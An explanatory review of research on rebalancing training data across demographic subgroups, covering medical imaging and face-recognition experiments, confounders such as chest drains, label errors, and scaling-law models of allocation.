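# Why rebalancing training data does not always improve accuracy on underrepresented subgroups, and what pre-trained representations have to do with it

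## What rebalancing is and why it is expected to help

Rebalancing changes how much different parts of a dataset influence a machine-learning model during training, usually so that a group with few examples counts for more. Engineers can collect more examples of the group, drop examples of everyone else, repeat the group's existing examples, or give those examples more weight. The usual motive is fairness. Classifiers that read X-rays, mark school tests or flag abusive comments often make more mistakes on people who are rare in their training data, and the obvious fix is to give those people's examples more influence in training.

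Rebalancing does not always help. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained a chest X-ray classifier in two stages and found that it did as well on older patients when the second stage included none of them as when it included only them. The first stage had used a random sample of the same X-ray collection, so the model had already seen some older patients. A skin-lesion classifier in the same study did lose accuracy on images from one source when the second stage included none of them. They argue that the effect of rebalancing depends on how far the model already separates the two groups internally after the first stage.

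The better age group to train on can depend on the model and the number of positive examples. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets in Medical Imaging*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect an enlarged heart using X-rays from only younger or only older patients, then tested them on all patients. For a model specialised in chest X-rays, older-only training performed better with 100 positive examples and younger-only training with 500. For a general-purpose image model, the advantage shifted toward older-only training as the number of positive examples increased.

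### The terms

A subgroup is a part of the data that shares an attribute, such as patients over 60, X-rays taken from the side, or comments posted before 2017. A subgroup's allocation is the fraction of a fixed-size training set that comes from it. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) defines this as α_g = n_g / n, where n is the size of the training set and n_g is the number of examples from subgroup g. For example, 1,000 images out of 10,000 give an allocation of 0.1. Allocation sensitivity is how much a subgroup's test performance changes as its allocation goes from 0% to 100%. It was roughly zero for the older patients above.

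Pre-training is the first stage of training, on broad data, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a specific task. A hospital might take a network pre-trained on a million assorted X-rays and fine-tune it on 5,000 of its own to detect fluid around the lungs. Just before its final classifier, the network turns each image into a list of, say, 1,024 numbers, called the image's latent representation. X-rays in which the network detects similar features get similar lists.

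Forms of fine-tuning differ in whether they can change the latent representations. Last-layer fine-tuning retrains only the final classifier, which has about a thousand weights in this example, and leaves every latent representation unchanged. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights in the network, so the representations can change. Low-rank adapters keep the original weights frozen and train two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 16,000 weights instead of a million, and the latent representations can still change.

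Plain accuracy is misleading for comparing subgroups when a disease is more common in one of them. In the X-rays that Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues used, 6.2% of older patients and 0.9% of younger ones had an enlarged heart. A useless model that called every heart normal would be right for 93.8% of the older patients and 99.1% of the younger ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative examples, so this model would score 50% in both groups. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring has an AUROC of 0.5, and a model with an AUROC of 0.74 ranks the sick patient higher in 74% of such pairs.

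Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, so a model with 92% accuracy on one group and 81% on another scores 81%. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, define a group as a combination of attribute and label, as does much of the benchmark literature. Under this definition, men and women with and without a disease make four groups, whereas a medical study would usually treat men and women as two subgroups.

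### Four interventions that go by one name

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them from group A. Several methods can raise group A's share of the training signal to half, but they leave the model with very different data to learn from.

| Intervention | Distinct images from A | Distinct images from everyone else | A's share of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
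| Add 8,000 new images from A | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| Shift shares, total fixed at 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Drop images from everyone else | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Reweight or repeat A's images | 1,000 | 9,000 | 50% |

Adding data is the only one of these methods that takes nothing away from any group, but it changes both A's share and the size of the whole set. If A's accuracy then rises, the cause may be the larger training set of 18,000 images rather than A's larger share.

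Changing the groups' shares while keeping the dataset the same size removes that ambiguity, which is why Alloula and colleagues did it. It requires adding 4,000 images of A, either newly collected or drawn from a larger pool, and removing 4,000 images of other people. If accuracy on A stays flat, images of A improve it about as much as images of anyone else do. Adding images of A without removing others could still help, since 8,000 extra images of anybody might. Alloula and colleagues leave growing datasets to future work. Changing the shares can also change the label mix by accident. With the disease rates above, randomly replacing younger patients with older ones would add more enlarged hearts. To avoid this, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues held the numbers of positive and negative examples equal across their age groups.

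If no more images of A are available, the engineer can still raise A's share by discarding images of everyone else until the groups are equal in size. In the example, this reduces the total to 2,000 images.

Reweighting keeps the same training examples but changes how much each one counts. Its standard form, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each example by its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the training set. If A should make up half the population, each of its images gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and every other image gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Rolf and colleagues point out that the weighted average loss is correct in expectation, but when a group is badly under-represented, its large weights make the estimate noisy, because all the information about A still comes from the same 1,000 images.

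*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small direct comparison between adding new examples and repeating existing ones. The researchers trained a language model to mark short science answers by Californian eighth-graders. It had about 1,400 training answers per question, very few of them high-scoring answers from pupils still learning English. The gap between those pupils' scores and other pupils' scores was larger when the model marked the answers than when humans did. The researchers then added either 20 new high-scoring answers from English learners or 20 repeats of existing ones. On the first question, the excess gap fell from 0.028 points (on a scale from 0 to 2) to 0.010 with the new answers and did not change with the repeats. On the other four questions, the difference between the two remedies was smaller than the variation across ten training runs, though 20 answers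 is a very small addition.

Repetition can also reduce accuracy. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that worst-group accuracy collapsed on two standard benchmarks when they repeated or upweighted the rarer class over long training runs. They attribute this to overfitting, where the network memorises the few rare examples. They also warn that terminology varies between papers; what they call upsampling, Idrissi and colleagues call reweighting.

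### The case for balance

Most classifiers learn by minimising their average loss over the training set, and that average is a sum of the groups' own averages weighted by their shares:

L = (n_A / n) · L_A + (n_B / n) · L_B

where B is everyone outside A. The gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, splits in the same proportions. With A at 10%, a change to the weights that lowers B's loss by 0.01 and raises A's by 0.08 still lowers the total, by 0.001, and training will tend to make it. At equal shares the same change would raise the total by 0.035. Among the science answers, high-scoring ones from English learners made up less than 1% of the data, so their pull was close to nothing.

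In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) add that the problem can reinforce itself. When a product works badly for some people, they stop using it, so the next round of data includes even fewer of them, and a model that started out fair can become unfair.

The argument assumes a conflict between the groups, which may not exist. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the same dividing line between sick and healthy is best for everybody, a group is not disadvantaged by being a minority. If the best lines differ and the model is too simple to learn both, it learns the one that suits the majority. A more flexible model could learn both, but training is not guaranteed to find them.

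There is a second argument for balance, from scarcity. Some of what a model has to learn is common to all groups and some is peculiar to one, and only that group's examples teach the peculiar part. Rolf and colleagues work this out for a linear model in which d features affect the outcome identically in both groups, while each group has its own constant added on. With σ² for the random noise in the outcome, the expected squared error on group g is

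σ² · (1 + 1/n_g + O(d/n))

Examples from any group shrink the last term, but only examples from g shrink the middle term. The middle term adds 10% to the unavoidable error with 10 examples from g and 0.1% with 1,000, so going from 1,000 to 5,000 would barely reduce the error. These numbers do not apply to a neural network, which has far more than one constant to learn about each group. Still, the formula suggests that the number of examples from a group can matter more than the group's share of the data, and that most of the benefit may come from the first examples added.

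*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) makes the most general case for collecting more data. It splits a group's expected error into variance (how much the model would change if trained on a different sample), bias (how far the typical model falls short of the best possible one) and noise (what even the best possible model gets wrong with the inputs available). Variance is higher when the sample is small, so adding examples reduces it. Reducing noise requires measuring something new about each person, however many examples there are.

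Experiments seemed to support the theory. Idrissi and colleagues found that simply balancing the groups did about as well as more elaborate methods on three of four popular benchmarks, though in all four the attribute is linked to the label.

European law reflects a milder form of the same expectation. The current text of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. It does not require each group to have an equal share of the data. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. These products include medical technologies, according to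 the trade association MedTech Europe.

### Higher accuracy and a smaller gap

People who call for rebalancing often want both better results for the rare group and a smaller gap between that group and the rest. Suppose a model scores 80% on the rare group, A, and 90% on the rest, B. If both scores rise by five points, A's accuracy improves but the gap stays at ten points. If B's score instead falls to 80%, the gap closes even though neither group's accuracy has improved.

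*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the second outcome levelling down. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports that the methods that equalised error rates between groups did so by worsening performance for all of them. Weak models can also have small gaps. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that several vision-language models had small gaps between demographic groups on chest X-rays but substantially lower overall performance than the best models. A gap can also narrow because the lagging group improves. In *FairGen* (2026), adding synthetic medical images to the training data raised AUC for male patients, the lagging group, from 0.71 to 0.74 and brought the two sexes closer together.

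Changing the data mix will not close some accuracy gaps between groups. Petersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which chest X-ray classifiers trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for certain diseases, including collapsed lung. One possible reason is that breast tissue obscures part of a frontal X-ray. Chen and colleagues would call this noise. They prove that when noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected error on both only if it is given new information or its predictions are worse than the best achievable ones.

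Allocation sensitivity concerns the first of the two aims, a subgroup's own performance. Even if subgroup A's accuracy does not change with its allocation, the gap between A and B can still widen or narrow. Within a fixed budget, adding examples of A means removing examples of B, which may lower B's accuracy.

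## Experiments that add or remove a demographic group

### Sex in chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained the same classifier on sets of chest X-rays with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They used two public collections: NIH ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and CheXpert, with 224,316 images from 65,240 patients. Their main model was DenseNet-121, a standard image network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They fine-tuned the whole network to detect 14 chest conditions. They kept the number of images constant, gave the male and female sets equal numbers of cases of each disease, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

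Models trained only on men had a lower AUROC on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, its AUROC averaged over the diseases was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference between a 50% share and a 100% share, so half of the images in an all-female set could be replaced with images of men without measurably reducing performance on women. This supports a minimum share for each sex, somewhere above 25%. *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (2024) similarly reports that adding men to a training set of skin lesion images improved performance on men even when women remained the majority.

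Three years later, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, repeated the X-ray experiment but used only one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease if there was one. Some patients in the NIH collection have a single X-ray and one has 184, so using every image can let a few people dominate training. The team fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet50, another standard image network, separately for each disease on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women. They used ten random splits and always tested on equal numbers of men and women.

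For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the NIH images, men had the higher AUROC at every share of women in the training set, even when it contained no men. In CheXpert, women had the higher AUROC at every share. If under-representation alone caused the gap, the sex that made up most of the training set would always have the higher AUROC, and the lines for men and women would cross as the share of women rose. For most combinations of disease and dataset, they did not cross.

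Weng and colleagues found that the share of women in the training data still affected performance on both men and women, strongly for some diseases. Performance can be highly sensitive to allocation even if the gap between the sexes never closes. Suppose women's AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.83 as their share went from 0% to 100%, while men's fell from 0.90 to 0.86. Men would have the higher AUROC throughout, but each sex would benefit from more images of its own.

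Breast tissue had been the main suspected cause of the gap because it can leave the lungs underexposed. To test this, Weng and colleagues cropped out the bottom two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the model was trained on. Women's anatomy is the same in both collections, so the cause is probably something specific to the NIH images or their labels.

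In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) identified chest drains as a likely explanation. Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can score well by detecting the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Olesen and colleagues' model was more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, in both collections and both sexes, whether or not the patient had the condition.

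Drains are not equally common in men and women, and the imbalance differs between the collections:

| Images with a visible chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax present | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax present | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax absent | 23.0% | 14.7% |

A model that relies on drains will miss more sick women in NIH and raise more false alarms about men in CheXpert, which fits the reversal. When Olesen and colleagues equalised the frequency of drains between men and women in the CheXpert test set, the gap between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. They could not repeat this on NIH, where only images with pneumothorax had drain labels. Non-experts supplied some of the labels, and the best and worst groups of cases also differed in what other illnesses the patients had. Still, this is the best available explanation for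 the pneumothorax gap. It also explains why rebalancing by sex did not close the gap, since changing the share of women in training does not change how often drains appear in the test images.

Olesen and colleagues used the same method to find a second possible shortcut, for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They compared the groups of healthy cases on which the model did worst and best. Heart-monitor wires were visible in 95 of 100 images sampled from the worst group and 10 of 100 from the best. They suggest that the wires may explain the gap between the sexes for this disease, but they did not test this by equalising how often the wires appeared.

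A COVID-19 study seems at first to show no effect of sex. In *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) tested 11 sex ratios, from all men to all women in steps of 10%. Each experiment used a DenseNet-161 pre-trained on ImageNet, with 700 images of COVID-19 patients and 700 of other people. Mean accuracy over five repetitions stayed between 97.57% and 98.35% for distinguishing COVID-19 from normal X-rays, and between 97.21% and 98.92% for distinguishing it from other pneumonia.

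This is weak evidence that sex does not matter. The researchers varied the sex ratio only among the COVID-19 patients and kept the comparison group half male and half female. They also reported accuracy for men and women combined, so a loss for women could have cancelled out a gain for men. The COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and the rest from a different collection, so the model could have scored well by detecting an image's source. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on one age band at a time, and accuracy was higher on patients closer in age to the training group. But the bands differed greatly in size. In the comparison with normal X-rays, they ranged from 105 COVID-19 images for patients over 80 to 1,496 for patients in their sixties.

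### Outlining organs in scans

Some researchers have run the same kind of experiment on segmentation, where a model marks which parts of a scan belong to an organ. The usual score is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the region an expert marked, and B is the region the model marked. The score is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap.

In *A systematic study of race and sex bias in CNN-based cardiac MR*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022) used heart scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on sets of 176 people and tested it on 84 others. In one experiment, they varied the share of women while keeping the training set half Black and half white. In two others, they varied the share of Black or Asian participants, filled the remaining places with white participants, and kept the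 numbers of men and women equal. The table gives each group's median Dice score.

| Group's share of the training set | Women | Black participants | Asian participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.955 | 0.924 | 0.912 |
| 25% | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 50% | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.972 |
| 100% | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.974 |

Scores hardly changed for women but rose by 0.046 for Black participants and 0.062 for Asian participants. About 70% of each rise came from the first quarter of the training set. The network, sample size and scanning protocol were the same throughout, so allocation sensitivity must depend on which attribute the researchers vary.

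The racial bias may come from something other than differences between hearts. The Black participants were on average about six years younger than the white ones and almost five kilograms heavier. In earlier work, Lee and colleagues found no confounder that explained the effect, but they did not rule one out. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later heart study by Lee and others traced the bias to parts of the image outside the heart, and that cropping the images narrowed the gap.

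Danaee and colleagues' own experiment shows that the choice of model matters too. They trained each model to outline the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, on scans of 30 to 33 people from a single group: Black women, Black men, white women or white men. They compared three neural networks with an older method that aligns expert-labelled scans with the new scan and combines their labels. Training on people of the same sex as the test subject made no significant difference for any method. Training on people of the same race raised the Dice overlap score by about 0.02 for the older method and 0.01 for one of the networks, UNesT. For nnU-Net, the difference was 0.000.

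So with the same scans, one model can be sensitive to the groups' shares of the training data while another is not, although the networks also differed in their training settings. A physical difference between groups also need not make a model sensitive to their shares. In the expert's outlines, the structure differed in volume between men and women, yet matching the sexes did not help. However, with about 20 test subjects per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

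A group can even do better when the training set leaves it out altogether. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained nnU-Net on abdominal CT scans of only men or only women, using the same number of people for both sexes within each dataset. The scans came from two public collections, TotalSegmentator (1,082 people) and AMOS (500 people). They measured the effect on a group as the difference between the two models' Dice scores, divided by the average of the two:

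ΔP = (D_other − D_own) / (½ · (D_other + D_own)) × 100%

D_own is the group's score after training on its own members, and D_other is its score after training on the other group. A positive value means the group did better without its own members in the training set.

For women's left kidneys in AMOS, ΔP was 1.25%, with a Dice score of about 0.97 for the all-male training set and 0.96 for the all-female one. The overlap differed little, but a separate measure of how far the model's outline strays from the expert's implies that the all-male model's error was only about a quarter as large. Women's livers in AMOS scored higher with the all-female set (0.97) than with the all-male one (0.94). In TotalSegmentator, scores for men's kidneys fell by about 6% when the training set contained no men, with the left kidney dropping from 0.96 to 0.90.

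Čevora and colleagues suggest that diversity in the images matters more than diversity in the patients' recorded characteristics. A network trained on kidneys of many sizes should segment an unfamiliar one more accurately, whoever the patient is. They used the standard deviation of organ volume in each training set as a rough measure of diversity. For left kidneys in AMOS, this was 43 ml among men and 37 ml among women, and in TotalSegmentator it was 80 ml and 69 ml. An all-male training set would therefore give the network a wider range of examples, which could explain why it did well on women after training only on men, but badly on men after training only on women. Dice scores also tended to be higher after training on more varied organs, most clearly in TotalSegmentator.

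Their results by age fit this account less well. In both collections, the left kidneys of people under 50 scored better after training on people over 70 than after training on other people under 50. Yet kidney volume varied less in the older group (69 ml against 82 ml in TotalSegmentator, and 41 ml against 43 ml in AMOS). Shape or texture might still vary more among older people, but the study did not measure either. Some of the unexpected results may also be due to chance. With 32 comparisons of Dice scores by sex and age, one or two would pass the usual 5% significance test even if composition had no effect.

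Pre-training does not seem to have played any part in these results. Čevora and colleagues mention none, and Danaee and colleagues trained nnU-Net from scratch in its default configuration. Alloula and colleagues explain flat results by what a model has already learned to separate before fine-tuning. That cannot explain why nnU-Net segmented women's kidneys better with men's scans, because the network had learned nothing beforehand. Their explanation may still hold for pre-trained models, but there must be at least one other reason why a group's own data can fail to help it.

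### Alzheimer's disease

One such reason is that examples from some groups may be more useful for everybody. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, trained two models to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The first was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which used only age and three brain volumes. The second was a neural network with 337,000 weights, which used the whole three-dimensional scan. They varied the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%, while keeping the training and validation sets at a combined 379 people, 34.1% with Alzheimer's disease.

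The share of women in the training set did not affect the logistic regression. The researchers did not find this surprising, because its inputs were fixed in advance, whereas the neural network had to learn from the training set which features to use. The neural network improved for both men and women when the training set included more women. The clearest evidence came from a harder test, in which the models had to predict which patients with mild memory problems would develop the disease. Accuracy on this test rose significantly for both sexes as the share of women increased.

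Petersen and colleagues suggest that the disease looks different in the two sexes at diagnosis, so that scans of women make better training examples, but they did not test this. They also point out that the software that prepared the scans relied on reference brains from earlier studies, so the models received some information about both sexes even when the training set contained only one. This flaw could hide part of the effect of the training set's composition. When they varied age instead of sex, most of the relationships between composition and accuracy were not significant, but the models tended to be more accurate for younger people when the training set included more of them.

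A neural network for this task can also be more accurate for women when the training set is balanced. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained 50 networks on scans from the same research database after matching men and women in number and age. Balanced accuracy was 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men. The sexes did not differ significantly on two of three clinical scores, and differed only weakly on the third in some of the splits, so more severe illness among the women probably does not fully explain the gap. The disease may be harder to detect in men's scans. The study did not vary the share of women, so it does not show whether training on a larger share of men would have helped.

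### Face recognition

The experiments on faces are much larger. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. The sets came from two photograph collections, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2, and had about 1.3 million or 1.9 million images each. They used three loss functions and tested every model on four sets of faces, which gave 24 comparisons for each sex. They measured the percentage of genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) that a model accepted at a false match rate of one in 100,000.

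Men did best with all-male training data in 20 of the 24 comparisons, while women did best with all-female data in only 6. With the most accurate combination of loss function and training data, women scored 97.7% on one set of Caucasian faces after all-female training and 94.9% when the training set had no women. Men scored 99.5% after all-male training and 90.9% when it had no men. Both sexes benefited from their own data here, but men's accuracy improved about three times as much.

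In other cases women did much better with some men in the training set. With a simpler loss function and VGGFace2, African American women scored 63.2% after all-female training and 77.6% when men made up a quarter of the people in the set. Balanced training did not produce equal scores either, and men scored higher in all but two of the 24 comparisons. A few of these comparisons mean little, because models trained on VGGFace2 with one of the loss functions failed almost completely on one of the harder test sets. Albiero and colleagues blame mislabelled and poor-quality images.

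In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with race. Their training collection sorts 28,000 people into four equal categories: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained models on one category at a time, then asked them whether two photographs showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs from each category. These are the results for ArcFace, the most accurate of the four methods they tried in most cases:

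| Faces in the test | Accuracy after training on the same category | Best accuracy after training on another category |
|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 71.5% (Caucasian) |
| Asian | 71.8% | 76.4% (Caucasian) |
| Caucasian | 89.1% | 82.4% (African) |
| Indian | 75.8% | 81.2% (Caucasian) |

With all four methods, accuracy on African and Caucasian faces was highest after training on the same category, while accuracy on Asian and Indian faces was highest after training on a different one.

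The photographs may account for much of this. Asian and Indian faces in the training data tend to fill more of the picture than the test faces do, whereas African and Caucasian faces are about the same size as the test faces. A model trained on the Asian category may therefore have learned from close-ups and then been tested on more distant shots. Gwilliam and colleagues also found that the categories that produced better models had faces that were more spread out in the network's internal representation. This resembles Čevora and colleagues' idea about kidneys, but with only four categories to compare, it is little more than a suggestion.

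Gwilliam and colleagues then tried 89 mixtures of the four categories, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person. They argue that including slightly more African faces gives fairer results than exact balance. The variance between the four categories' accuracies was 13.5 with 25% of each category and 8.2 with 30% African faces. But it was 12.2 with 28% African faces, and since the 28% and 30% mixtures are nearly identical, the difference between their results may be mostly noise.

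Another of their experiments shows that the benefit of adding images of a group can depend on which people are in them. Starting from ten images each of 2,500 people per category, they added 12,500 images to one category, using either five more images of each person already in it or ten images each of 1,250 new people. Both versions gave the category the same share of the data, but adding images of the same people improved accuracy more in all but one of the pairings of training and test category.

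### Confounders and label errors

Varying a group's share of the training data while holding the total size constant is more informative than testing a single model. For example, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one X-ray model did better on men than on women in three public collections, and that performance followed the make-up of the training data. But results from only one training mix can't show how the model would have done with another. Larrazabal and colleagues replaced men with women in the training set, and AUROC for women rose. Unless the rise was due to chance, the new images must have caused it.

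Replacing men with women also changes everything else that goes along with sex in the dataset, so it is hard to tell what about those images helped. In Albiero and colleagues' face sets, for example, the all-male sets had more people aged 50 to 69 than the all-female ones and fewer aged 16 to 29. Čevora and colleagues matched their groups as closely as they could on scanner, hospital and type of scan, but they consider it nearly impossible to isolate a single variable because many others go unrecorded.

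Wrong labels are a different problem because they affect testing as well as training. Software extracted the labels in both large X-ray collections from radiologists' reports. Weng and colleagues point out that such software can record a sick patient as having no finding when the radiologist writes "no change from previous".

To look for such errors, they compared two ways of picking one image per patient, at random or with a preference for images labelled as diseased. The second gave considerably better test performance, especially on NIH. They take this as strong evidence that many images labelled "no finding" do show disease. But if every patient who ever had the disease contributes a diseased image, the healthy images all come from patients who never had it. Those images may be easier to tell apart from diseased ones, which could explain part of the improvement.

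Errors in test labels can make a group's accuracy look less sensitive to its share of the training data than it is. Suppose that 10% of the test labels for women are wrong at random, and that adding women to the training set raises the model's true accuracy on them from 80% to 90%. The measured accuracy would rise from 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so a ten-point gain would look like eight. If the labels for men were all correct and the true accuracy were 90% for both groups, men would appear to be eight points ahead, and no change to the training mix would remove that gap.

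The chest-drain study suggests equalising a suspected cause and checking whether the effect disappears. This only works if someone suspects the right cause and labels it in hundreds of images. Alloula and colleagues try to avoid this requirement by varying the shares of many attributes and checking whether a single measurement of the pre-trained model predicts which of them matter.

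## Curves that relate a group's error to its share of the data

Most of the experiments above tested only a few shares, so they cannot show how a group would have done at the shares in between. A scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training data, could provide estimates for those shares. An engineer could fit the formula to small training runs and then calculate the best data mix for a large run.

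Chen and colleagues gave each group its own curve, in which error falls towards a fixed floor as the group's examples accumulate. Their formula ignores whatever the model learns about one group from another group's data. Rolf and colleagues added a term for that:

loss_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the total number from all groups. The own-group term, σ_g² · n_g^(−p), shrinks only with more examples from group g. The pooled term, τ_g² · n^(−q), shrinks with more examples from any group. The floor, δ_g, is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

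A group's error in the linear model from the first section has this shape. The floor is the random noise in the outcome, the own-group term is the error in estimating the group's constant, and the pooled term is the error in estimating the feature weights that the groups share.

If group A's share of a 10,000-example training set rises from 10% to 50%, the pooled term and the floor stay the same because the total is fixed. With σ² = 1 and p = 0.5, the own-group term falls from 1/√1,000 = 0.032 to 1/√5,000 = 0.014. With σ² = 0, the own-group term is zero at both shares, so A's loss does not change. The flat results for older X-ray patients look like this second case.

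The formula also implies that discarding examples from outside group A cannot help group A, since n_A stays the same and n falls. The formula has no term for reweighting.

### The best mix depends on the goal

The population loss is the average of the groups' losses, weighted by each group's share of the population, γ_g. If p is the same for every group, Rolf and colleagues prove that the mix with the lowest population loss gives each group a share proportional to

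(γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

At that mix, swapping one group's example for another's no longer lowers the population loss. For a minority that makes up 10% of the population, with equal σ and p = 0.5, the formula gives a share of about 19%. These are the own-group terms for the example above, leaving out the pooled term and the floor:

| A's share of the training set | Group A | Everyone else | Population average |
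|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0316 | 0.0105 | 0.0126 |
| 19% | 0.0229 | 0.0111 | 0.0123 |
| 50% | 0.0141 | 0.0141 | 0.0141 |

Even if the only goal is to minimize the average loss over the population, group A should make up more than 10% of the training data. At a 10% share, adding an example from A lowers the average loss three times as much as adding one from the majority, because the model has seen so few examples from A. But the average loss changes little near its minimum. Raising A's share from 10% to 19% lowers the average loss by only 3%, while A's own term falls by more than a quarter.

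Equal shares are best for the worse-off group here, provided that the two groups also have the same pooled term and floor, but they make the population average 15% higher than it is when A's share is 19%. The optimal allocation therefore depends on what is being optimised, and it also depends on σ. If A's σ were twice the majority's, its best share for the population would be 37%.

*Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented example to show how far the goals can diverge. A researcher has a fixed budget to label satellite images from four countries. Images from one country cost twice as much as the others, and images from another are half as informative about that country. Always sampling from the country with the lowest performance score brings all four to 18.8. Maximising the average score gives 17.3 in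 the two countries with expensive or less informative images and 25.5 in the other two. Compared with maximising the average, equalising the scores raises the two lower-scoring countries by 1.5 points each and lowers the others by 6.7 each.

### Fits to five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on two image datasets, using a fine-tuned, pre-trained ResNet-18, and on three datasets of text or tables, using simpler models. They first varied the groups' shares from 0% to 100% while keeping the total size fixed. In CIFAR-4, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, population loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images, it rose when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20%. In the middle range of shares, population loss barely changed in any of the datasets, though the losses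 of individual groups could change considerably.

Reweighting was a poor substitute for a better mix of groups in the training data. It helped most when a group's share was close to 0% or 100%, had little effect on the two random-forest models, and raised the loss for book reviews.

They then added runs with different total sizes, for up to 1,240 results per dataset, and fitted the formula with separate exponents for each group. The table uses those exponents to show how much each term shrinks when the number of examples it depends on grows fivefold, as n_g does when a group's share rises from 10% to 50%. "None" means the fitted pooled term was practically zero.

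| Dataset and task | Group | Own-group term shrinks by | Pooled term shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4: moves by air or land | Animals | 53% | None |
| | Vehicles | 58% | None |
| ISIC: benign or malignant | 55 and over | 28% | None |
| | Under 55 | 19% | 38% |
| Goodreads: rating from a book review | History | 11% | 45% |
| | Fantasy | 3% | 47% |
| Mooc: online student earns a certificate | Secondary education or less | 20% | 64% |
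| | More than secondary | 10% | 63% |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Women | 3% | 61% |
| | Men | 29% | 55% |

In CIFAR-4, a group's error depended almost entirely on the number of its own examples, which is plausible, since a model learns little about horses from photographs of cars. In Goodreads, Mooc and Adult, the total number of examples mattered more. In ISIC, images of older patients helped the model with younger ones, but not the reverse. One possible reason is that 31% of the older patients' lesions were malignant, compared with only 8% of the younger patients', so the older group supplied most of the cancers.

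These estimates are uncertain. The fitted floor in Adult is 0.16 for men but zero for women, which would mean that with enough data the model would never misjudge a woman's income. More likely, the women's own-group term, with an exponent of only 0.018, falls so slowly that the data cannot distinguish it from a floor. Rolf and colleagues found that the estimates also shifted with the choice of training runs and the smallest group size they included. When they gave the model features that revealed a person's sex, the women's exponent rose from 0.018 to 0.14.

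### More data can raise the loss

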